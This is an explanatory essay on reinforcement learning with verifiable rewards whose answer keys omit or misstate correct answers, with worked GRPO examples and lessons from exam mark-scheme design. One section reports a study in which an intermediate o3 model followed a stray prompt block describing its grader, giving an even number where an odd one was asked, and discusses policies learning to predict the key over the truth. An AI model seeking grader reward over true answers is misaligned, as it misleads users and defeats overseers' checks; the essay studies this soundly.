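# Rewards that penalize correct answers missing from the answer key

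## How an answer key becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring each response with an automatic check and making high-scoring responses more likely. For questions with short answers, the check usually compares the model's final answer with one stored alongside the question. This works well when a question has one right answer, but many questions have several. For example, five living species are correct answers to "Name a mammal that lays eggs": the platypus and four species of echidna. If the only stored answer is "platypus", a model that correctly replies "echidna" gets the same score as one that replies "kangaroo".

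The stored answer is the *reference answer*, and a question's *key* is the set of reference answers that count for it. A *valid answer* is any correct answer, whether or not the key contains it. The *grader* is the rule, program, second model or person that assigns the score. Most graders contain a *checker*, which decides whether a response and a reference answer are equivalent. A *false negative* is a correct response that the grader marks wrong, and a *false positive* is a wrong response that it marks correct.

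### Three ways to miss a key

A checker can reject a correct response because its wording differs from the answer key's. "Duck-billed platypus" names the same animal as "platypus", but a checker that requires identical strings rejects it. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a physics question about the work needed to push a box. The reference answer was "4.9 J" and the model wrote "4.9 N·m". A newton-metre of work is a joule, so the response was right, but the rule-based checker rejected it. A better checker can fix such errors, and a language model used as the checker accepted this response.

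"Echidna" misses the key for another reason, which is that it is a different valid answer. It does not mean "platypus", so a checker that only tests for equivalence to the key is right to reject it, but the rejection is still a false negative. Only a longer key, or a grader that can judge truth without one, would help. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A²SEARCH*. They separate aliases, such as "NDZ" for the politician Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, from alternative answers, which differ in meaning from the reference and have their own evidence. In MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require several linked facts, they found that 27.6% of the training questions had more than one valid answer. Language models judged whether the evidence was good enough, so the figure is an estimate, but it is far too large to be explained by a few careless questions.

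The key can also be wrong. Some people call echidnas spiny anteaters, and a writer who shortens that to "anteater" in the key to a question about egg-laying mammals has stored an animal that bears live young. Every true answer then scores 0 and "anteater" scores 1, so one bad entry produces both false negatives and false positives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, found that the only remedy that worked for wrong references was verifying them again. A builder can therefore learn little about what to repair from an error rate that combines wording, missing answers and wrong keys.

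### The training loop

RLVR trains a model by repeating one cycle thousands of times. Researchers call the model the *policy* because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Given the egg-laying question, for example, it might put 50% of its probability on responses that end in "platypus" and 35% on responses that end in "echidna".

The cycle starts by sampling several responses to the same question from the policy. The responses differ because sampling is random. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the reasoning model that made the method popular, reports sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step.

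The next step is to extract the final answer. The model is prompted to reason first and then put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box or between a pair of markers, and a rule copies whatever is there. A response may mention both platypuses and echidnas in its reasoning, but only the word in the box is graded.

The checker then compares the extracted answer with the key. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used exact string matching. Other checkers use numerical or symbolic comparison, or a language model. The choice strongly affects how many correct responses the checker accepts.

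The simplest reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, also tried a score between 0 and 1, taken from the probability that a checking model assigns to its verdict. Ma and colleagues start from 1 for an accepted answer and subtract 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, up to 0.5. They meant to discourage long-winded answers, but the formula uses the absolute difference, so a correct answer can lose half its reward for being much shorter or longer than the reference. Neither method adds a missing correct answer, such as "echidna", to the key.

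Last comes the update, which turns the rewards into changes in the policy. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the policy ought to do, so that there is something to compare each reward with. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. For response i, with reward r_i, the *advantage* is

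A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for all the rewards in the group. In words: take the response's reward, subtract the group's average reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage means that the update makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. Two brakes limit the movement. One caps how much credit a single update can earn by changing a response's probability, and the other penalizes drift away from an earlier copy of the model.

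Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the egg-laying question, of which four end in "platypus", three in "echidna" and one in "kangaroo". The table shows the advantages under the one-word key and under a key that also includes "echidna".

| Final answer | Responses | Reward, key "platypus" | Advantage | Reward, key "platypus" or "echidna" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| platypus | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.38 |
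| echidna | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.38 |
| kangaroo | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −2.65 |

Under the one-word key, half the group scores 1, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The update pushes equally hard against "echidna" and "kangaroo". Under the longer key, the update favors "echidna" and concentrates the penalty on "kangaroo", the one wrong response.

*DeepSeekMath* gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. Training therefore makes correct reasoning about which mammals lay eggs less likely when the response ends in "echidna". If the same reasoning also appears in responses that end in "platypus", the increases and decreases in its probability partly cancel, and most of the remaining change is to the words where the two answers differ.

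The penalty also depends on the other responses in the group. If all eight responses end in "echidna", they all get the same reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. Su and colleagues set the normalized rewards to zero in such cases, on the grounds that the question is too hard or too easy for the current policy. Eight "echidna" responses would count as "too hard" even though they are all correct. The one-word key therefore makes a valid alternative less likely only when the policy sometimes produces the reference answer too. Gupta and Joshi describe two common variants of GRPO, one that drops the division by the standard deviation and one that filters out groups with identical rewards. When a group contains both answers, "echidna" gets a negative advantage under either variant.

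Gupta and Joshi define the false-negative rate as the probability that a correct response scores 0, and the false-positive rate as the probability that a wrong response scores 1. In the group of eight, the one-word key rejects three of seven correct responses, a false-negative rate of 43%, with no false positives. This rate doesn't show that the errors are systematic. The key rejects the same correct answer every time it appears. Such patterns matter because, as *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports from controlled experiments, overall error rates are a poor guide to whether training slows down, stalls or breaks down.

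### From mathematics to questions with several answers

The term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. *Tulu 3* replaced the usual reward model, a network that learns to imitate human preferences, with a verification function for mathematics problems and for instructions that a program can check. This approach appealed partly because it was harder to cheat. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them in long training runs. With rule-based rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a number.

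Ma and colleagues give two reasons why the field began with mathematics. Competitions and exams supply questions in bulk, and simple rules can check the answers. The answers are also very short. Su and colleagues measured the average reference answer at one word in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems. If a problem's answer is 42, there is no different correct answer for the key to leave out. A model might write "42.0" or "forty-two", but a better checker can recognize these as the same answer.

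Skill in mathematics did not reliably carry over to other subjects. Ma and colleagues describe a model whose mathematics scores improved greatly while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by 4 to 6%. Developers who wanted broader ability needed questions from other subjects, and exams were an obvious source. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) started from 192,000 multiple-choice medical questions and rewrote a selection as open-ended ones. Su and colleagues did the same with 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects, including law, economics and psychology. They removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference answer.

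This conversion can change what counts as correct. The egg-laying question has exactly one right answer when the options are "platypus", "kangaroo", "bat" and "whale", but it has several when the options are removed, and the key still lists only one. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues excluded questions with more than one correct answer and had a language model, GPT-4o, remove others whose answer might not be unique. About 40,000 questions remained after all their filters. They also abandoned exact matching because so many medical terms have aliases. However, the filter catches only questions for which GPT-4o can think of alternative answers, and it discards questions with several correct answers, which are common in medical practice.

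Other filters can fail to remove questions whose answer key omits a correct answer. Ma and colleagues had a model attempt each question eight times. They dropped the question if all eight attempts failed, which suggested it was faulty, or if all eight succeeded, which suggested it was easy. The egg-laying question would survive this filter if the attempts split between "platypus" and "echidna" and the check against the reference accepted only "platypus". GRPO penalizes "echidna" under the same conditions, even though it is correct.

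Training with search extended answer-key rewards to general-knowledge questions. Jin and colleagues trained models to query a search engine while reasoning, with exact match against one gold answer as the only reward. The models improved by an average of 41% and 20%, depending on their size, over standard methods of answering from retrieved documents, so even a crude reward can evidently teach a model a good deal. But Zhang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks in this area also assume a single correct answer. Such benchmarks can show that a model matches keys more often, but not how training affected its other valid answers.

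### What the policy may learn

The central question is whether such rewards teach a model to predict the examiner's answer instead of giving the true one. A model that has learned to answer "platypus" every time may have changed in any of three ways, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

The model may have *narrowed*, meaning it has settled on one valid answer and dropped the others. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) argues that training for a single answer often has this effect. In its example, a patient has fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, and a blood count and a urine test are both appropriate. A model that always proposes the blood count is never wrong, but a doctor who consults it for ideas will not hear about the urine test. Narrowing is the mildest of the three outcomes because the model's answers are all still correct. It is also fairly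 easy to detect by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answer ever varies.

The policy may instead *predict the key*, giving the answer most likely to be in the key whether or not it is true. This looks just like knowledge until the keys are wrong in a consistent way. If an exam's authors all worked from an outdated textbook, the outdated answer scores 1 throughout, and a policy can learn the pattern and extend it to new questions. The model then gives false answers, which score well on a test whose key was written by the same people. It can learn to do this without any notion of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The hospital was a proxy that happened to score well, and the habits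 of question-writers would be a similar one. Testing against a corrected key exposes the fault, and training on one can help remove it.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, gave an even number. They picked this transcript for its clarity, so it shows that the behavior exists but is little evidence of how common it is. They also found that o3's tendency to favor what the grader rewards increased over the course of training. They compared stages of one training run and did not vary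 how complete the answer keys were, which leaves open whether rejecting valid answers contributes to the tendency.

Højmark and colleagues concede that the boundary between predicting the key and reward-seeking is not sharp, since a model's awareness of its situation comes in degrees. The difference still matters because a habit learned from exam keys should do most of its damage on similar questions, while a reward-seeking model can pursue reward in any task it believes is scored, including tasks with no key. When it believes nothing is scoring it, it is unclear what would guide its behavior. Reward-seeking is also harder to correct. During training, a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences earns the same reward as a model that wants to do what its developers intend, so the reward does not separate the two. Penalizing the bad behavior may only teach the model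 something new about what the grader rewards.

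## What the reward favours when several answers are correct

Suppose the writer of an exam question could have stored any of several answers and stored one of them. The policy can't see which. Write k(y) for the probability that the writer stored answer y. If a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward for answering y is

E[reward for y] = 1 × k(y) + 0 × (1 − k(y)) = k(y)

The formula has no term for whether y is true. Truth affects the reward only because the writer of the answer key is more likely to store some true answers than some false ones.

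A policy that gives each answer y with probability π(y) earns the sum of π(y) × k(y) over all answers. This is a weighted average of the k(y), so it can't exceed the largest k(y). The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the answer that the writer was most likely to store. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among fixed options, states the same result. The expected reward there is the probability of the stored option, which is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

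Probability applies here even though the key to any one question is fixed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that the outcome is settled once the model has answered, but a predictor with limited information is still uncertain about it. In practice, k(y) is a frequency over questions that the policy cannot tell apart. If training repeats one question until the policy has memorized its key, the policy can simply give that answer.

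Researchers who study how to pay people for information arrived at the same formula earlier. In the ESP game, for example, two players see the same image and score when both type the same word. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, show that if a match pays 1, the expected payment for a report is the probability that the other person made the same report. An honest report therefore earns the most only if the person making it thinks others most likely saw the same thing. A customer who dislikes a highly rated product may reasonably expect the next reviewer to like it, and so earns more by praising it.

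Such a reward can also favor vague answers. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give the example of a player who is rewarded for matching another player's answer. The player recognizes a woodcock but types "bird", because the other player may not know the species. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls these schemes "disguised guessing games". Two players can also agree to type the same word for every image, as *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes. An answer key fixed before training cannot adapt to the policy in this way, but the policy still does best by guessing what somebody else wrote.

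### When true answers split the probability

The writer's most likely answer is correct whenever the most common correct answer is more common than the most common mistake. Being right more often than wrong does not guarantee this.

Bananas, tomatoes and grapes are all correct answers to "Name a fruit that botanists class as a berry", but strawberries are not, despite their name. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that answer-key writers store "banana" with probability 0.3, "tomato" with 0.2, "grape" with 0.1 and "strawberry" with 0.4.

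| What the policy answers | Expected reward | Chance that the answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always "strawberry" | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always "banana" | 0.3 | 1 |
| Each fruit as often as writers store it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Banana", "tomato" and "grape" equally often | 0.2 | 1 |

The answer key's writers are right 60% of the time, but a wrong answer has the highest expected reward. Writers give that answer with probability 0.4, while the three correct berries share the remaining 0.6, an average of 0.2 each. A policy that spreads its answers evenly over the correct berries therefore earns half as much, on average, as one that always gives the wrong answer.

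This happens more easily when there are more true answers. If n true answers are equally popular and every writer who errs makes the same mistake, the mistake wins once its probability exceeds 1/(n + 1). With one true answer, more than half the writers must make the mistake for it to win. With two, the threshold falls to a third, and with ten, to about 9%.

A false answer is most likely to earn the highest expected reward when writers split evenly among the correct ones, but writers often have a favorite. If 80% of them store "platypus" for the egg-laying mammal, no false answer can earn more, and the best policy is truthful. The reward then only narrows the policy's answers, because each "echidna" lowers its expected reward. The same narrowing happens among the berries if the policy never gives a false answer, because moving probability from "tomato" to "banana" always raises the expected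 reward.

Puri and colleagues observed a difference of this kind in medical diagnosis, where several conditions can fit the same symptoms. For each patient, they drew 30 diagnoses from a model trained to give one answer and 30 from a model trained to give three at a time. The first model produced about four distinct diagnoses on average and the second about eight. Part of the gap arises because the second model's training also required the three answers in each response to differ.

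### One group of eight

A single GRPO update shows how training moves the policy towards higher expected reward. Suppose the stored answer is "banana" and the policy writes eight responses, of which two say "banana", three say "tomato", one says "grape" and two say "strawberry". Six responses are correct (all except "strawberry"), but only the two that say "banana" match the stored answer.

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each "banana" gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and every other response gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. As in the egg-laying example, a correct response that misses the key gets the same penalty as a wrong one. Here four correct responses miss the key and two responses are wrong, so two-thirds of the total penalty falls on correct responses.

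Small changes in the formula do not alter this. *OR Else* (2026) points out that software packages may compute the standard deviation differently. If the code divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight, the advantages become +1.62 and −0.54. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, scores a miss as −1 instead of 0. The advantages stay the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

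The size of the push depends on how many responses match. If q is the fraction of the group that earns the reward (the notation of *Token Hidden Reward*, 2025), a match gets +√((1 − q)/q) and a miss gets −√(q/(1 − q)). A single match in a group of eight gets +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all or nearly none of the responses are right. When a question has many true answers, few responses may match the key even if all of them are true, and the update then pushes each rare match especially hard. Because of this extra weight, GRPO does not follow the expected reward exactly, but variants that drop the division avoid that distortion.

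Like the eight "echidna" responses earlier, a group with no match gives no gradient. This happens often when the writer stored an unusual answer. If a policy says "grape" 10% of the time, the chance that it never says "grape" in eight tries is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

*DAPO* filters out groups whose responses all get the same reward and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. This saves computation on mathematics problems. On questions with several correct answers, it fills the batch with groups in which a correct response gets a negative advantage if it doesn't match the answer key.

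### Confidence that the answer matches

Asking the policy how sure it is does not bring truth back into the reward. Damani and colleagues trained models to give both an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Their reward is

R = m − (c − m)²

where m is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the answer matches with probability p, the expected reward is

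p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second form shows that the policy should report c = p for any given answer, which removes the penalty and leaves p². It should therefore choose the answer with the largest p. Damani and colleagues prove both points, but they call p the probability that the answer is correct. When the key is incomplete, p is the probability that the answer matches the key.

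In the berry example, answering "strawberry" with 40% confidence earns 0.16 on average, and answering "banana" with 30% confidence earns 0.09. Bananas are berries, but a policy that answers "banana" with 100% confidence earns an average of 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40. It would do better to answer "kangaroo" with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

The method worked as designed. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, and checked the answers by exact string match. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers marked correct, was 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy barely differed (63.0% and 62.1%). The result is useful for predicting when a model's answer will match the key, but it can't show whether the model's confidence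 is right about true answers that the key omits, because a string match marks those answers wrong.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that a model grader trained with a squared-error score learns to report the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. That is the right target for predicting annotators' preferences, so the score itself is not the problem. But on a question of fact, the share of writers who would put an answer in the key is a poor substitute for the probability that the answer is true.

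*SanSi* uses a related reward to keep the policy from always giving the same answer. It subtracts the probability the model assigned to its answer from the reward for that answer, so a match gets a higher reward when that probability was low. The best policy then reproduces the distribution of the stored answers. In the berry example, the policy would keep answering "tomato" and "grape", but it would also answer "strawberry" 40% of the time, because the reward doesn't distinguish the popular mistake from the true answers.

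Multiple correct answers can also distort confidence estimates from methods that need no training. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 ways of estimating a model's confidence on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of valid answers rose, the models were right more often, but their estimated confidence fell because the methods counted disagreement between correct answers as uncertainty. Adding up the confidence of several likely answers largely corrected the estimates. A reward that compares one response with one stored answer can't use this correction.

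### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A careful person might answer the berry question with "There are several". That is true, but it earns 0 because it does not match "banana". The answer "banana, tomato or grape" is better than the one in the key, but it also earns 0 under exact matching. "I don't know" earns 0 as well.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response to a grader that gives every answer a 0 or 1 and every abstention a 0. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader accepts. Since the grader accepts something, at least one answer has a positive chance of scoring 1, which is better than a certain 0. The proof does not require the accepted answers to be true, so it also applies to a key with gaps or errors. If a policy gives "strawberry" a 1% chance of being in the key,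 answering "strawberry" has a higher expected score than abstaining.

This scoring is common in tests as well as training. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, though its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Rewarding abstention changes what models do. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a score of 1 to both correct and openly uncertain responses. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It still answered some questions, although full credit for uncertainty would in theory make it best to abstain every time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead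 adjusts the size of the reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

Penalizing wrong answers can backfire when several answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point. With a complete key, a model that can name one berry should answer. With the one-word key, "banana" has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and even "strawberry" has −0.2, so the best policy is to answer "I don't know", although the model can name three correct answers. A bonus for abstaining has the same effect once it exceeds 0.4. The key needs to be fairly complete before a builder penalizes wrong answers, or the model will learn to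 avoid questions because they have many correct answers.

### Why tracking the truth may still win

The berry example depends on a popular mistake, and most questions do not have one. For a question about the capital of France, the best way to predict the key is to know the capital. Keys are mostly right, which is the best reason to doubt that the reward teaches a policy to predict the examiner's answer instead of finding the correct one.

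The incentive to learn the examiner's mistakes may also be tiny. On the berry question, "strawberry" earns 0.1 more than the best true answer. If two questions in a hundred were like that, a policy that learned all the popular mistakes would gain an average of 0.002 per question. Learning to answer one more ordinary question in a hundred would gain 0.01, five times as much.

Experiments with people partly support the objection. Lehmann describes a randomized trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 participants and ten forecasting tasks. The researchers told one group that it would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy. That group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people who had no incentive. The participants may well have assumed that the superforecasters knew more than they did, in which case seeking the truth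 was a sensible way to predict them. In another study, Court and colleagues paid people for being close to the median guess of a film's box-office revenue. The same people were much more accurate when the researchers scored them against the real outcome on other questions, although those questions may have been easier. Predicting a reference is a good way to reach the truth when the people who supply the reference know more than the predictor, which should happen less often as models come to know more than the people who write their answer keys.

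Training results also show that a policy can learn a lot from a bad key. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Its score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But the reversals were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn from them. An analysis by Rad and colleagues likewise predicts that random errors mostly slow learning, as long as they are not too frequent. A policy can learn to repeat an error that is consistent, such as when the key's writers all believe that strawberries are berries.

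The objection also overstates the evidence for truth-tracking. When the writer's most likely answer is true, a truth-tracking policy that gives the best-known true answer will match a policy that predicts the key. Both earn the same reward, so the reward favors neither. Their rewards can differ only on questions where the key differs from the truth, and there the reward favors predicting the key. That preference may be weak, but the reward on other questions doesn't offset it. Something else would have to favor the truth, such as what the model learned before RLVR, or the difficulty of spotting which questions have a popular wrong answer.

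Questions with several valid answers are not rare, as the 27.6% found in MuSiQue suggests, but for most of them the answer the question writer preferred is probably true. These questions can therefore show whether the policy's answers narrow, but not whether it would say something false to match the key. Testing that requires questions whose stored answer is wrong in a way the policy can predict.

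Available error rates give only a rough idea of how often this happens. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which grades individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Neither dataset is a set of short factual questions, and the figures include isolated slips, which a policy cannot predict on a new question. In an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, but the checkers had usually rejected these because of language, formatting or notation, not because question-writers held false beliefs. Predictable errors are therefore likely to be much rarer than these figures suggest, and more common in subjects where textbooks repeat an outdated claim than in arithmetic.

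Their rarity also makes the problem hard to detect. If two questions in a hundred resemble the berry question, an ordinary test of 500 contains about ten on which the policies' expected scores differ. With a gap of 0.1 on each, the policy that predicts the key would beat the truthful one by an average of one point in 500, which is too little to notice. To distinguish the policies, a test would have to deliberately include more questions on which the key and the truth disagree.

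## Writing questions and keys that allow for other correct answers

How often an answer key is wrong depends on how people write the question as well as the key. Exam boards have long dealt with this problem, since candidates can complain when they lose marks for correct answers. Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008), in *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, studied the exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16, and proposed a procedure for writing better ones.

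Pollitt and colleagues call the set of all possible responses to a question its *outcome space*. A marker has to judge every likely response in that space using a *mark scheme*, the exam boards' term for a key plus instructions for applying it. Pollitt and colleagues sort responses by whether they are good or poor, whether the examiner expected them, and whether candidates actually gave them. Responses that the examiner didn't expect and no candidate gave don't matter, which leaves six sets. The table gives an invented example of each for the egg-laying question.

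| | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and given | platypus | kangaroo |
| Expected but not given | duck-billed platypus | crocodile |
| Given but not expected | echidna | anteater |

Good answers that the key's writer didn't expect, such as "echidna", are the dangerous ones. They match nothing in the key, so they score 0, as unexpected poor answers rightly do. An expected answer that nobody gives wastes only the time it took to write down. A human marker who has heard of echidnas may notice the problem and ask a senior examiner, but a program that compares strings can't, so every unexpected good answer becomes a false negative.

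### Where mark schemes fail

Pollitt and colleagues analysed 1,913 items from five boards' exams in business studies, geography, and design and technology. They searched the question papers and mark schemes for faults, so their roughly sixty examples show how mark schemes fail but not how often.

Pollitt and colleagues class questions by how tightly each constrains the answer. A *very constrained* question asks for a number, a word, a short phrase or a choice among options, and the marker only has to decide whether the answer is right. An *unconstrained* question, such as an essay title, leaves the answer open, and the marker judges its quality. Most of the exam items were *semi-constrained*, with answers from a phrase to several sentences long. These are the hardest to mark because the marker has to judge correctness and quality together. Loosening the constraints even slightly can make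 a short list of right answers inadequate. Removing the options from multiple-choice questions, as Su and colleagues did, loosens the constraints considerably.

Very constrained questions can also have correct answers that the key omits. One item asked for a hardwood commonly used to make children's toys, and the mark scheme accepted only beech. Pollitt and colleagues found a guide that the British Toy and Hobby Association had written for pupils taking this subject. It recommended beech, elm and cherry, so a pupil who followed the guide and answered elm or cherry could lose the mark.

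A geography item had the opposite fault. It asked pupils to explain in detail how glaciers wear down the land, and the mark scheme gave one mark for each of nine listed points, up to four marks, with no way to treat some points as essential. Pollitt and colleagues point out that a pupil could get full marks for writing that the glacier moves slowly under gravity and smooths the surface over time. That answer leaves out the mechanism, which is that rocks in the moving ice scrape the ground.

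Mark schemes that list separate points can also give the best answer too few marks. Another item offered two marks for each of two advantages of a carbon-fibre bicycle frame. "Lighter" and "stronger", suitably explained, earned four marks in total, while "a good strength-to-weight ratio", which covers both, earned two. A policy trained on this mark scheme could learn to split one good point into two simpler ones.

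Some examiners avoided the problem of missing answers by telling markers to accept "any relevant answer". This rules out no answer in advance, but each marker has to decide what is relevant. If the grader is a language model, that decision depends on the model's own judgment.

### Writing the question last

Pollitt and colleagues recommend drafting the mark scheme before the question, almost the reverse of the traditional order. The writer starts with the idea of a task, meaning the knowledge or skill that a good answer would demonstrate. The writer then describes the desired outcome space, which is how the answers of strong candidates should differ from those of average and weak ones. Next, the writer drafts the mark scheme, including answers that are not good enough. The writer drafts the question last, and its sole purpose is to get candidates to attempt the task.

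A second person then works through the draft as an anxious, borderline candidate might, considering how the candidate would read the question, what would come to mind and what they would write. The two revise the question and the mark scheme together. Pollitt and colleagues suggest adding a third person who doesn't know the subject, because experts overlook ambiguities. For example, they say that only a chemist would see nothing odd in asking which fraction has the highest percentage.

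The wording matters because people who know the right answer to a question can still get it wrong. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers printed the word "shape" in capitals in a question that asked pupils to describe the shape of a valley. The share of pupils who succeeded rose from 8.3% to 37.5%. Evidently, many pupils had failed the original question because of how they read it, not because they didn't know the answer.

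People who build rewards usually inherit their questions and keys. They can still use the procedure by writing down the outcome space of each question, comparing it with the key, and correcting the question or the key, whichever is at fault.

### Listing answers or stating a principle

A mark scheme can list the answers that earn credit or state the principle that makes an answer worth credit. A list is easy to apply, but it omits correct answers its writer didn't think of. A principle covers those answers too, but the grader has to interpret it.

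AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review of research for England's exam regulator, reports that some researchers prefer a clear statement of the principle to an attempt to anticipate every possible response. The review found little detailed research on mark schemes and few clear conclusions, so this preference is closer to expert opinion than to an experimental result. The most consistent theme was the need for clarity. One national English test gave its markers four kinds of guidance: the objectives of each question, illustrative content, descriptions of performance and sample responses. The guidance included the principle, but the markers remained unsure about several important points, and the reviewers thought the amount of detail had obscured the principle. Long grading instructions for a language model may have the same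 weakness, though this evidence comes only from human markers.

*Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2008) compared examiners' marks on 1,012 items from 38 exam papers with those of the team leaders who re-marked a sample of their work. The two marks agreed 99.4% of the time on one-mark items with a single accepted answer, and 96.7% of the time on one-mark items that left the marker to recognize acceptable variations. Among one- and two-mark items of this second kind, agreement was about four percentage points lower when the mark scheme contained more valid points than there were marks to give.

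Markers agreed slightly more on most of the looser items when the key had extra notes on acceptable variants, but less on items with a single accepted answer. Bramley suggests that a marker scanning quickly for one word may overlook the listed alternative. These are correlations, and the notes did not improve the best statistical model once it included the number of marks, the type of item and the surplus of valid points.

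Markers can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as when two markers both reject the correct answer "cherry". Bramley warns that an exam board could raise agreement by accepting only one of several valid answers, but that this would greatly reduce the exam's validity. Bramley calls the example "grossly unrealistic", but it fairly describes the one-answer keys in many training sets.

A string-matching checker applies a list of accepted answers consistently and doesn't overlook entries, even when the list is long. The main reason for keeping a human marker's list short therefore doesn't apply, and a builder who uses such a checker should include every valid answer that is practical to find. However, the checker can't apply a principle to an answer that isn't on the list.

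Another option is to narrow the question so that it has fewer correct answers. Bramley considers an item that asks for two types of rock, where any two of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic are correct. Asking for two types other than igneous leaves only sedimentary and metamorphic, but this is unfair to a pupil who knows igneous and only one other type. The same objection applies in training, because the narrower question has a complete key but no longer rewards everything the original was meant to reward.

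For questions that have to stay open, Pollitt and colleagues recommend listing likely answers and giving a principle for judging the rest. One design item asked pupils for a mechanism to tip a hopper, and the mark scheme's only criterion was that it be practical. They would have listed the most likely good and poor mechanisms, then defined "practical" for the others. Without such a list, they argue, each marker gradually builds their own, and these lists differ.

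### Errors that reached the SAT

The College Board sponsors the SAT, an American college admissions test, and the PSAT, its preliminary version. In the 1980s, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) wrote and scored both tests. Both organizations employed specialists but still published faulty answer keys.

In October 1980, 830,000 students took a PSAT with an item about two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose triangular faces were all equilateral and equal in size. Students had to work out how many exposed faces the solid would have if the pyramids were joined at a triangular face. The key gave seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and joining them hides two. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five and, according to TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids*, made a model to prove it. When the pyramids meet, two pairs of the remaining faces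 line up, and each pair becomes one flat face. Futility Closet's *The Pup Tent Problem* (2009) illustrates this with two square-based pyramids standing side by side. The triangular one fits the gap between them, which makes a tent with smooth sides.

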